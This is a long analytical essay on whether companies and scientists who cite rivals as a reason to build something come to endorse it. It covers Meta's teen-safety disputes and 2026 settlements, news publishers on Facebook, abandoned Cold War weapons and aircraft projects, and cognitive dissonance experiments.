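Snapchat, an app for disappearing messages, rejected Facebook's offer of about $3 billion in 2013. In August 2016 Facebook's Instagram introduced posts that vanished after a day and called them Stories, Snapchat's name for the feature. Instagram's head, Kevin Systrom, told TechCrunch that Snapchat deserved "all the credit". Four years later Instagram launched Reels, a feed of short videos much like TikTok's.

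Facebook was under pressure to copy its rivals. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, including a forecast that teenagers' use of the Facebook app in the United States would fall by 45% within two years. But Systrom did not say he wished nobody had invented Stories. People who copy a popular product usually think it is good, so copying alone doesn't show reluctance.

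In April 2018, when the Senate questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, Zuckerberg also cited competition from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him describing Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warning that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind. A news photographer captured his notes for the hearing, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

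In 2016, Bosworth's memo mentioned work that Facebook would probably have to do in China some day, and Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. By 2018, he was instead citing China as a reason for Congress to hold back, an argument that AI companies also took up.

He may have meant it. TikTok, owned by a Chinese company, soon became one of Facebook's toughest competitors. He also told the senators that sensitive features such as facial recognition should require special consent, so he was not rejecting every limit. But he had already been praising his own product for 14 years, so fear of China can't explain why he liked it.

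### Private accounts for teenagers

Lawsuits against Meta, Facebook's parent company, have made more internal documents public. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that US states relied heavily on these documents to argue that Meta understood the risks its designs posed to minors.

One dispute was over whether to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, which would make it harder for adult strangers to reach them. According to a plaintiffs' brief that a court made public in November 2025, staff recommended the change, but the growth team estimated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million active teenage users a year as a result. Meta made new accounts private for younger teenagers in 2021 and extended the default to all teenagers in 2024. The plaintiffs chose which documents to cite in order to win a case, and Meta accused them of quoting selectively.

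If the brief is accurate, the main obstacle was the growth team's concern about losing users, rather than a rival or a belief in connecting people. A company may lose users to a competitor, but even a monopoly would have had a financial reason to delay.

### Publishers and Instant Articles

News publishers had more reason to be reluctant. When a Facebook user tapped a news story on a phone in early 2015, the publisher's own site took about eight seconds to load. That May, Facebook launched Instant Articles with nine publishers, including the New York Times and the Guardian. The service stored their stories on Facebook's servers, so they opened almost at once. Publishers kept all the revenue from advertisements they sold themselves and 70% from those that Facebook sold for them. In return, they gave up visits to their own sites, where they could sell subscriptions and learn about their readers.

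In October 2014, as Facebook was sounding publishers out, the New York Times media columnist David Carr described the mood by comparing the company to a big dog running towards you in a park, when you can't tell if it wants to play or to eat you. The incentives resembled the prisoner's dilemma in the first section. A publisher that stayed out might lose readers to one that joined, but if everyone joined, none gained an advantage over the others and all depended more on Facebook.

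Some publishers did sound enthusiastic. The Washington Post decided in September 2015 to put all its stories on Instant Articles, and its publisher, Fred Ryan, said it wasn't "holding anything back". Ryan said he wanted to reach readers wherever they were, which is a reason to use Facebook but hardly praise for Facebook's role in distributing news. BuzzFeed was more clearly enthusiastic and had been publishing directly on other companies' platforms before Instant Articles existed. But its founder, Jonah Peretti, later became more critical, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. In December 2017 he complained that Google and Facebook paid publishers far too little.

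The New York Times stopped using Instant Articles after tests in late 2016 showed that links to its own site earned more. The Guardian left in the spring of 2017, also after trials. In January 2018 Pete Brown of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism checked a day's Facebook posts from 72 early partners and found that 38 had posted no Instant Articles. One day is a small sample, but it suggests that many had stopped using the format. Facebook closed the service in 2023.

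### The move into video

Publishers moved into video partly because Facebook paid them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that Facebook had signed contracts worth more than $50 million with about 140 media companies and celebrities to make live video, including about $3 million each for BuzzFeed and the New York Times. These payments make it harder to attribute the move to fear of competitors alone.

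Facebook's figures also made video look more popular than it was. In September 2016 the company admitted that it had overstated average viewing time, probably by 60% to 80%. It had divided total viewing time by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds, instead of by all views. If 40 people watch a video for one second and 60 watch for ten, the true average is 6.4 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 10.7. It is unclear how much this error influenced publishers, since advertisers were also asking for video.

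The news site Mic dismissed 25 people in August 2017 to concentrate on video. Its chief executive, Chris Altchek, told staff he believed deeply in making Mic the leader in visual journalism. This is the closest the publishers come to endorsement, and it may well have helped to justify a painful decision. But Altchek had given no clear sign of disliking video beforehand. Mic laid off most of its staff in November 2018 and sold itself to another publisher, after Facebook declined to renew Mic's video programme.

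Publishers that stayed on Facebook still lost readers. Facebook was changing its feed to show more posts from friends and family, and in January 2018 it announced that it would show less news. Slate, an online magazine, reported that its visits from Facebook fell from 28 million in January 2017 to under 4 million in May 2018.

Most of these publishers learned from results within two or three years. They could compare the revenue from an Instant Article with that from a link, and could leave without permission. In July 2017 the News Media Alliance, a trade group, also asked Congress to exempt publishers from antitrust law so that they could bargain collectively with Facebook and Google. The request is consistent with reluctance, although the publishers were seeking better terms rather than a limit on the technology.

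### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Researchers disagree about what social media does to users, which makes it harder to judge whether the platforms' praise for their own products is reasonable. According to one slide that Haugen leaked, Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. The figure referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and Meta replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, struggling girls were more likely to say that Instagram helped than hurt.

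Experiments have found small average effects. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. The lawsuits are about severe harm to a few people, which a small average effect does not rule out.

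According to the plaintiffs' brief, Meta's own 2020 study found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and the company then cancelled the project. Meta says the method was flawed. That may be true, but it would have been better to improve the study than to end it.

### Laws that would bind every rival

If platforms resisted safety limits mainly because they feared rivals, they should object much less to laws that bind every platform. They disagreed about the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Snap, which runs Snapchat, endorsed it. Meta did not, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, opposed it as a threat to free speech. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year.

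People can object to regulation on free speech grounds without being enthusiastic about social media. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) is worried about the power of social media companies but also thinks the First Amendment rules out many of the laws that state legislators have proposed.

Meta preferred a law that would make app stores verify users' ages and get parents' approval before a teenager downloads an app. Such a law would apply equally to all of Meta's rivals and put much of the work on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores.

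Australia is a better test, because its law covers most of the large platforms at once. Since 10 December 2025, they have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government at first planned to exempt YouTube. TikTok complained about this exemption for a rival, comparing it to banning soft drinks for minors but exempting Coca-Cola. The government dropped the planned exemption in July 2025, which removed the grounds for that complaint.

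The companies kept objecting. Snap argued that cutting teenagers off from their friends would not make them safer, and might push them to less safe messaging apps. The first claim is about the product's value and would make sense even without rivals, while the second is again about competitors, this time ones the law didn't cover. Most companies complied anyway, and in January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. Fewer children than that were affected, because many had several accounts and some found ways around the ban.

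### The trials of 2026

In January 2026, before the first trials, Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* defended the company's record and referred to letting teenagers "access the benefits of social media". The trials gave Meta a stronger reason to accept limits.

| Date | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico against Meta | Jury ordered $375 million in penalties |
| March | Young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury awarded $6 million, and Meta appealed |
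| May | First school district case | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled |
| August | New Mexico, second phase | Judge ordered $567 million and new safeguards, and Meta said it would appeal |
| August | States against Meta, Oakland | Settled for up to $17.1 billion |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | Settled for up to $300 million |
| October–November | Two teenagers, Los Angeles | Meta settled, then Snap |

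The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent, but a verdict about one young woman can't establish how social media affects teenagers in general. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. He limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, but the limit applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the $25 billion penalty another New Mexico judge imposed in October concerned privacy and hate speech, so it belongs to a separate dispute.

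The Oakland settlement came on 26 August, less than ten days into the trial. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) say in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the trial was due to last through October. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta's total of about $18 billion also includes a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion.

### What Meta would do alone

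The settlement sets one group of limits for Meta whatever its rivals do, and stricter ones that apply only if they join. Meta (2026) gives the terms:

| | Meta alone | If rivals adopt the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour per app |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep these limits | Five years | Ten years |
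| Meta's payments, including Texas | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Meta defends the condition by arguing that it "cannot do it alone". In *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026), Meta writes that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". This is the premise that abstaining changes nothing, applied to children's screen time. Some teenagers plausibly do switch apps, but Meta's own limit would achieve nothing only if all teenagers replaced every lost hour.

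Meta also weakened its argument by signing the agreement. It accepted a limit of about 60 hours a month regardless of what TikTok and YouTube did. This limit is stricter than the New Mexico judge's 90 hours, although parents can lift it. Fear of losing teenagers to rivals therefore did not stop Meta from accepting a unilateral limit once a jury was hearing evidence.

In some ways, Meta's offer of mutual restraint looks like one a reluctant competitor would make. Meta has agreed to annual audits, and if both rivals accept, it must pay about $5.3 billion more and give up more of teenagers' time. CTech reports that Meta still ran full-page newspaper ads urging them to join.

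But YouTube and TikTok would each have to pay a matching $5.3 billion as well as adopt the limits. A company that wanted only equal protection for teenagers would not need its competitors to pay. Platformer, a technology newsletter, accuses Meta of presenting a "game of prisoner's dilemma" as "moral leadership". The states may have wanted the matching payments too, since they would receive the money. Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors.

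Meta's accounts suggest that it did not expect both rivals to accept. It planned to record an expense of about $10 billion for the agreement, which is close to the present value of the guaranteed payments alone. If the instalments are equal, ten yearly payments totalling the guaranteed $12.7 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today at 5% interest, while payments totalling $18 billion are worth about $13.9 billion.

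TikTok first made a cheaper deal with one state, Alabama, which gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Keller considers TikTok's commitments weak compared with Meta's, so other states now have a less demanding model to copy.

Critics of the Meta settlement wanted limits on the product's design. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the Associated Press that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and he compared using the product to drinking, saying that two hours of alcohol a day is still bad for you (ABC News, *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough*, 2026). Autoplay and personalised recommendations stay on unless teenagers or their parents turn them off.

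### Did rivalry or belief do more to resist limits?

None of these actors meets all three parts of the test. Zuckerberg faced limits and cited rivals, but he had praised social media from the start. The publishers were often reluctant, but most criticised or left Facebook's services instead of enthusiastically endorsing them, and nobody proposed a safety limit that they could have refused. Altchek praised video warmly but hadn't clearly resisted it before.

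Endorsement seems to have played a larger part than rivalry in the companies' resistance to broad limits on their platforms. In Australia, they still defended the value of their products to teenagers after the law covered their main competitors. Rivalry mattered more in the settlement, where it determined how strict Meta's limits would be and how long they would last. Both arguments also suited companies that earn money from the time people spend on their apps, and the estimate of 1.5 million lost teenagers suggests that this financial interest could delay a safeguard even without either argument.

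## When did fear of a rival not end in endorsement?

The argument from competitive necessity doesn't have to end in endorsement. The physicists Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat believed that the Allies had to build an atomic bomb because Germany might, but neither came to praise it. The United States also abandoned work on a nuclear-powered aircraft, a supersonic airliner and biological weapons, even though it had a rival in each. These cases offer less hope of restraint, because the atomic bomb was built anyway and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the Americans gave theirs up.

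### The race with Germany

Szilard, a Hungarian who left Germany when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. After German chemists split the uranium atom, he helped write Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to support uranium research. Rotblat, a Pole working in Liverpool, joined the British scientists at Los Alamos in 1944. He thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

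Their fear was reasonable. HistoryNet points out that the Germans had also quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for uranium reactors, which had been damaged in an Allied raid. But Germany never seriously tried to build a bomb. In the winter of 1941–42, as the war turned against Germany, its Army Ordnance office asked physicists when they could deliver nuclear weapons. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, they replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. Army Ordnance kept the work at laboratory scale.

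Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, write that in June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that developing a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The rocket cost about 2 billion marks, roughly 200 times as much as all of Germany's wartime nuclear research. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, formally began that August, two months after Speer had decided against a German one.

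In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg, where German physicists had left their papers. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who concluded that month that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time". The Americans had spent more than two years trying to build a bomb before Germany did, after Germany had already decided not to pursue one.

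*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the scientists were still right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems fair, but it is harder to defend how few of them reconsidered when they learned more.

### Rotblat leaves and Szilard petitions

Rotblat began to doubt the project months before he left it. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then US allies. Rotblat could also see that if the Americans needed this long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. He kept working in case they had found a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned at the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked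 to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat published this account about 40 years later, and it may oversimplify what happened. His biographer Brown calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" but "no less noble" in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025). *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that some of his papers are inconsistent with his account. His later life is better evidence of what he believed. He moved from nuclear physics into medicine, campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

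Rotblat was the only scientist to walk out. He concluded from conversations before and after he left that most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those who did have qualms most often told him they stayed because they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

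Curiosity and ambition can keep people working on a weapon without making them think it is good. The argument that the bomb would save lives comes closer to endorsement, since it would make sense even if no other country could build one. But it is still about winning a particular war, and people who made it could consistently want to ban the weapon afterwards, as Rotblat says some of them planned to do.

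Szilard stayed on the project but tried to restrict the use of the bomb. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, about 70 scientists signed his petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan knew the terms of surrender and still refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes, thinks the bomb project changed, not Szilard's view of it. Its leaders started out building a deterrent against Germany and gradually came to plan a first strike on Japan, so the argument Szilard had accepted, which was about Germany, no longer applied.

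A programme can continue after its rival has dropped out even if its leaders don't endorse the technology. The Manhattan Project shows that this can happen because the leaders have found another enemy, or because many people (about 125,000 in that case) are already working on the programme and few want to stop.

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, historian Mark Walker says he thinks that without the German threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. The Soviets built their own bomb quickly partly because they had stolen American secrets. Fear of a German bomb, which did not exist, therefore helped to produce the Soviet bomb, and Truman's advisers then cited the Soviet bomb as a reason to build the hydrogen bomb.

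### A nuclear-powered aircraft

The US Air Force began studying nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946, years before the Soviet Union made them a priority. A reactor might keep a bomber in the air for a week or more without refuelling. The main difficulty was shielding the crew from radiation without making the aircraft too heavy to be useful.

The Air Force flew modified bombers 47 times between 1955 and 1957 to test the shielding, carrying a reactor that did not power the aircraft. *Swallow and Caspian Sea* (Garthoff, 2016), a history of the competition by a former CIA officer, reports that Soviet intelligence learned of one of these flights. Soviet officials took it as a step towards a nuclear bomber, and this gave momentum to the Soviet programme that the Americans would later cite as a rival.

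In November 1957, US intelligence analysts wrote that they had "no positive evidence" of Soviet research on nuclear aircraft, though they thought some work was probably under way. On 1 December 1958, the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviets were already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. It printed drawings and blamed the "technical timidity" of American leaders. Nine days later, President Eisenhower told reporters that there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the story.

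Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off* recounts that Leonard Harman, an engineer in General Electric's nuclear aircraft department, publicly called the article substantially accurate. Garthoff thinks somebody invented most of it to win support for the American programme. The magazine's editor later argued that whether the aircraft had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", because the United States was falling behind. Aviation Week's retrospective *1958* admits that the magazine once unwittingly furthered the cause.

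The intelligence agencies kept checking on Soviet progress, but some of the people checking wanted the American aircraft built. Garthoff counts 11 national estimates between 1958 and 1961 that discussed a Soviet nuclear aircraft. In eight of them, the Air Force's intelligence chief added a dissent predicting faster Soviet progress. Garthoff finds that the estimates changed more with how the American programme was faring than with anything learned about the Soviet one.

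Many groups had a stake in the programme. GAO, Congress's auditor, lists General Electric, Pratt & Whitney, Convair and Lockheed among the main contractors. The Air Force's contracts allowed fixed fees at about twice the rate that the Atomic Energy Commission paid the same companies. The congressional committee on atomic energy also supported the aircraft, and in 1958 it joined the Air Force and the Commission in blocking a National Security Council decision to cancel the programme.

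Yet even the Commission was unsure that anyone needed the aircraft. During one change of plan, it told the Defense Department that it would be "deplorable" to develop the reactor and then find there was no requirement for it.

Eisenhower cut the programme and left the decision about its future to Kennedy, who cancelled it on 28 March 1961. Kennedy was impressed by the success of American long-range missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour and had no crew to shield from radiation. Psychology experiments have found that people often struggle to abandon a project after spending heavily on it, but Kennedy had been in office for only two months and most of the money had been spent before he arrived. GAO puts the total cost at about $1,040 million over 15 years, during which no aircraft flew on nuclear power.

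The Soviet programme ended the same year, after test flights with a reactor on board showed that its shielding problem was just as bad. In 1959 Vasily Yemelyanov, who headed the Soviet agency for civilian atomic energy, had privately told Garthoff that his country was working on a nuclear aircraft because "it would be foolish not to". The two countries were partly copying each other, and neither had found a way to make the aircraft useful.

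The Air Force had wanted the aircraft before it could cite a rival, so this is not a case of reluctance turning into praise. Enthusiasts delayed the cancellation by about three years but could not prevent it.

### A supersonic airliner

Supporters of an American supersonic airliner could point to real rivals. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. In June 1963, one day after Pan American announced that it had taken options on six Concordes, President Kennedy proposed an American aircraft that would be better than any foreign one, with the government paying most of the development costs. Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966.

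The rivals then pulled further ahead. The Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968 and Concorde two months later, while Boeing was still redesigning its aircraft. President Nixon decided in September 1969 to build prototypes, saying he wanted the country to continue to lead the world in air transport. A review group he had set up that year and a separate panel of scientists under the physicist Richard Garwin had both been mostly unfavourable. The White House kept the Garwin panel's report secret, but Garwin testified against the project in Congress.

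Opponents of the supersonic airliner attacked its noise, its cost and the possible damage to the upper atmosphere. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom that is heard along the ground beneath its path. In 1964 the government had tested public tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, causing up to eight booms a day. About a quarter of the people surveyed said they could never learn to live with them. An airliner that could fly supersonic only over the ocean would have far fewer profitable routes.

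The Senate voted against further funding by 51 to 46 on 24 March 1971, a few days after the House had done the same. If three senators had switched sides, the project would have survived. The House tried to revive it in May, but the Senate refused.

Abandoning the American supersonic airliner eliminated thousands of jobs at Boeing, which was already laying off workers, but the United States lost little else. Only the British and French national airlines put Concorde into regular service, with 14 aircraft between them. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing's 747, which entered service in 1970, was slower than Concorde but carried several times as many passengers and sold around the world. The rivals did build supersonic airliners, but the argument from competitive necessity failed here because the United States was not much worse off when only they had the technology.

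### Biological weapons

The United States started a biological weapons programme during the Second World War, partly because it feared German and Japanese programmes, and later continued it to counter the Soviet Union. Some officers did come to present these weapons as humane. In 1959 the army's Chemical Corps ran a publicity campaign for agents that would make enemy soldiers ill without killing many of them, much as Amos Fries had promoted gas in the 1920s.

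Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, limited research to defence and had the existing stocks destroyed. He did not wait for Moscow to do the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the option of building the weapons.

Nixon's reasons for giving up germ weapons were largely practical. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. They are also cheap, so a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from showing poorer countries how to make germ weapons. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

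A substitute like this changes the prisoner's dilemma described at the start. A country that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons gains less from being the only one with germ weapons and loses less if only its rival has them. If a germ weapons programme costs more than it adds in both cases, the country is better off without one whatever its rival does, even if it has no moral objection to the weapons.

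The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, creating a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

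In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

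American restraint had a serious drawback. For almost two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union developed weapons that the United States had given up, including smallpox, against which most countries were ending vaccination. Nixon's example failed to persuade Moscow. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections, the United States could not easily prove its restraint.

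It is less clear that keeping its biological weapons would have made the United States safer. The American arsenal had not stopped the Soviets from building their own. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and no attack came. Better intelligence, inspections and more work on vaccines would have addressed the danger more directly than an American stock of anthrax.

### What the abandoned projects had in common

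| | Atomic bomb | Nuclear aircraft | Supersonic airliner | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone check the rival's progress? | Yes, but had an answer only in 1944 | Yes, with little evidence | Yes, the rivals flew in public | Yes, but poorly |
| Was there a substitute? | None that seemed as quick against Japan | Long-range missiles | Large ordinary jets | Nuclear weapons |
| Had groups that would profit formed? | Yes, but they had little need to lobby | Yes, and they lobbied hard | Yes, and they lobbied hard | Few outside the army |
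| Was the decider independent of the builders? | Partly, as Truman relied on the project's leaders | Yes, a new president | Yes, Congress | Yes, the president |
| Outcome | Built and used | Cancelled after 15 years | Cancelled after 8 years | Renounced after more than 25 years |

All three abandoned projects had a substitute, and the person or body that made the decision was not building the technology. Industrial lobbying delayed the end of the nuclear aircraft and nearly saved the airliner. Biological weapons had few commercial backers, and that project ended without a comparable fight in Congress.

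Being able to check on a rival seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Nixon gave up biological weapons while knowing little about the Soviet programme, and Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner although Concorde was already flying publicly.

Accurate intelligence doesn't always stop a race, either. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at exactly four, against about 40 American missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

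A substitute and an outside decider are not enough either. Truman had both in the case of the hydrogen bomb, and approved it anyway.

These comparisons can't show how often the argument from competitive necessity ends in restraint, because three of the four cases were chosen because somebody stopped. They also can't separate the causes, since four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and four cases cover at most four of them. Some of the conditions also depend on each other, since a president can overrule the builders more easily when another technology can do the same job. A substitute is also easier to recognise in hindsight. In 1963 Boeing had not yet designed the 747, so few people knew how well it would sell.

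The substitutes also limit what we can learn from these cases about restraint in general. Kennedy gave up the nuclear-powered bomber while expanding the missile force, and Nixon gave up germ weapons while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads. Neither decision shows what the president would have done about a dangerous technology that had no substitute.

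## Why would people come to like what they felt forced to do?

Glover's reluctant weapons scientist has a motive to decide that the work was good all along, but Glover offered no experiments showing that people act on such motives. Psychologists have run many since the 1950s. Cognitive dissonance, the best-known theory they tested, predicts that people are less likely to come to like the work when a rival threatens them. Their enthusiasm fits better with a newer theory about how people adjust to what they think they can't avoid, though much of its evidence comes from small studies of students and voters.

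Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* describes rationalisation in two steps. First, after acting, a person makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action reasonable. Second, the person often adopts them. An official who defends a weapon in public may have taken only the first step, and the experiments test whether the second tends to follow.

### A dollar for a lie

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as "this weapon is vile" and "I am building it". The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to reduce this discomfort. One way is to change their opinion of what they have done, since they usually can't undo it.

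In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had Stanford students do two deliberately boring tasks for half an hour each: filling and emptying a tray of spools, then turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told some of them that an assistant hadn't turned up, and offered to hire them to tell the next student that the tasks had been fun. He paid some $1 and others $20, a large sum at the time. An interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in then asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

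Each group had 20 students. On average, those who had not lied rated the tasks −0.45, those who had lied for $20 rated them −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 rated them +1.35. The two paid groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie but $1 isn't, so the students paid $1 had to find another way to make sense of what they had said.

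Besides being small, the experiment excluded students unevenly. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped seven of the 27 students in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group, including some who refused the money or admitted that the tasks were boring. Those students were probably among the least likely to change their minds, so dropping more of them from the $1 group may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

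### Why a rival should protect against conversion

In Festinger's theory, the discomfort depends on a fraction, D ÷ (D + C), where D is everything that clashes with the action and C is everything that supports it. If a reluctant builder's objections and reasons for building each add up to 6, the fraction is a half. If fear of an enemy raises the reasons to 18, the fraction falls to a quarter. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a stronger reason for building should always leave less discomfort to remove.

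A rival therefore has the same effect as the $20. A physicist who believed in 1942 that Hitler might soon have an atomic bomb had an excellent reason to build one and could go on hating the bomb, which is roughly what Szilard and Rotblat did. Simple dissonance theory predicts the most conversion among people whose reason for building was only just good enough, such as someone who could easily have taken another job, so it doesn't predict the turn to endorsement in cases like Szilard's and Rotblat's.

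The theory also predicts that people will feel strain when a rival disappears and their work continues. Rotblat removed the strain by leaving the project. The Stanford students couldn't back out in the same way because they had already told the lie. The Chemical Warfare Service campaigned for gas as a humane weapon just after it no longer had an enemy to fight. This fits the theory, but the Service also had a budget to defend.

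People can also reduce the discomfort by exaggerating their reason for acting. The experimenter had told the students that the lie was necessary for the research, and the $1 group rated the research as more scientifically important than the $20 group did, although the difference could easily have been chance. A weapons builder could do the same by overestimating the rival. This would make the builder more fearful but not more enthusiastic, so talk of a race could increase without leading to endorsement. The US Air Force's repeated forecasts of a Soviet nuclear-powered aircraft fit this pattern, though ordinary lobbying explains them just as well.

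### A test in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose, and the researcher reminds half of them that they can refuse. Students who feel free to refuse have less of an excuse for writing the essay, so the theory predicts that their opinions will change more.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries to test this prediction. In most laboratories, the unwelcome policy was a rise in tuition fees. A third group wrote about other issues the university should look into. Students rated the policy from 1 to 9 (most favourable), and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

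| Group | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Opinion before | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Argued for the policy on instruction | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other issues | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 |

Reminding students that they could refuse made them feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations). Arguing for the policy did have an effect, as students who argued for it with the reminder ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about something else.

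Critics replied that the students who simply received an instruction still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that in nine earlier studies that claimed to find the effect, the equivalent group reported feeling even freer. They also list about 100 earlier experiments of this type. Only four of those averaged more than 35 people per group, and none had published its plan of analysis in advance. The experiment that the 39 laboratories used as their model had ten people per group and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

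In the study by Sleegers and colleagues, students given less choice changed their attitudes as much as the others did. This weakens the idea that having a good excuse for doing something keeps people from coming to like it. Sleegers and colleagues don't think they have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one method, and they varied choice rather than payment.

Self-persuasion may be the reason, since people who have to think up arguments for something may find some of them convincing. Arguing for the policy did make students more uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts, but among those reminded of their freedom, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the policy afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drove the change. If self-persuasion is the better explanation, the people most at risk of being converted are those who write the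 speeches and budget requests, even if they have a good excuse for writing them.

The students had only five minutes to write, and they still strongly opposed the policy afterwards, with an average score of 2.6 out of 9.

Free-choice experiments, another classic method, have a different problem. People rate several things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down, as if people were talking themselves into their choice. In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose your true liking is 7 for one record and 5 for another, but ratings are imprecise and you give both a 6. You will probably choose the first record, and your next ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 5. The gap between your ratings has grown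 from 0 to about 2, but your choice only revealed a preference you already had.

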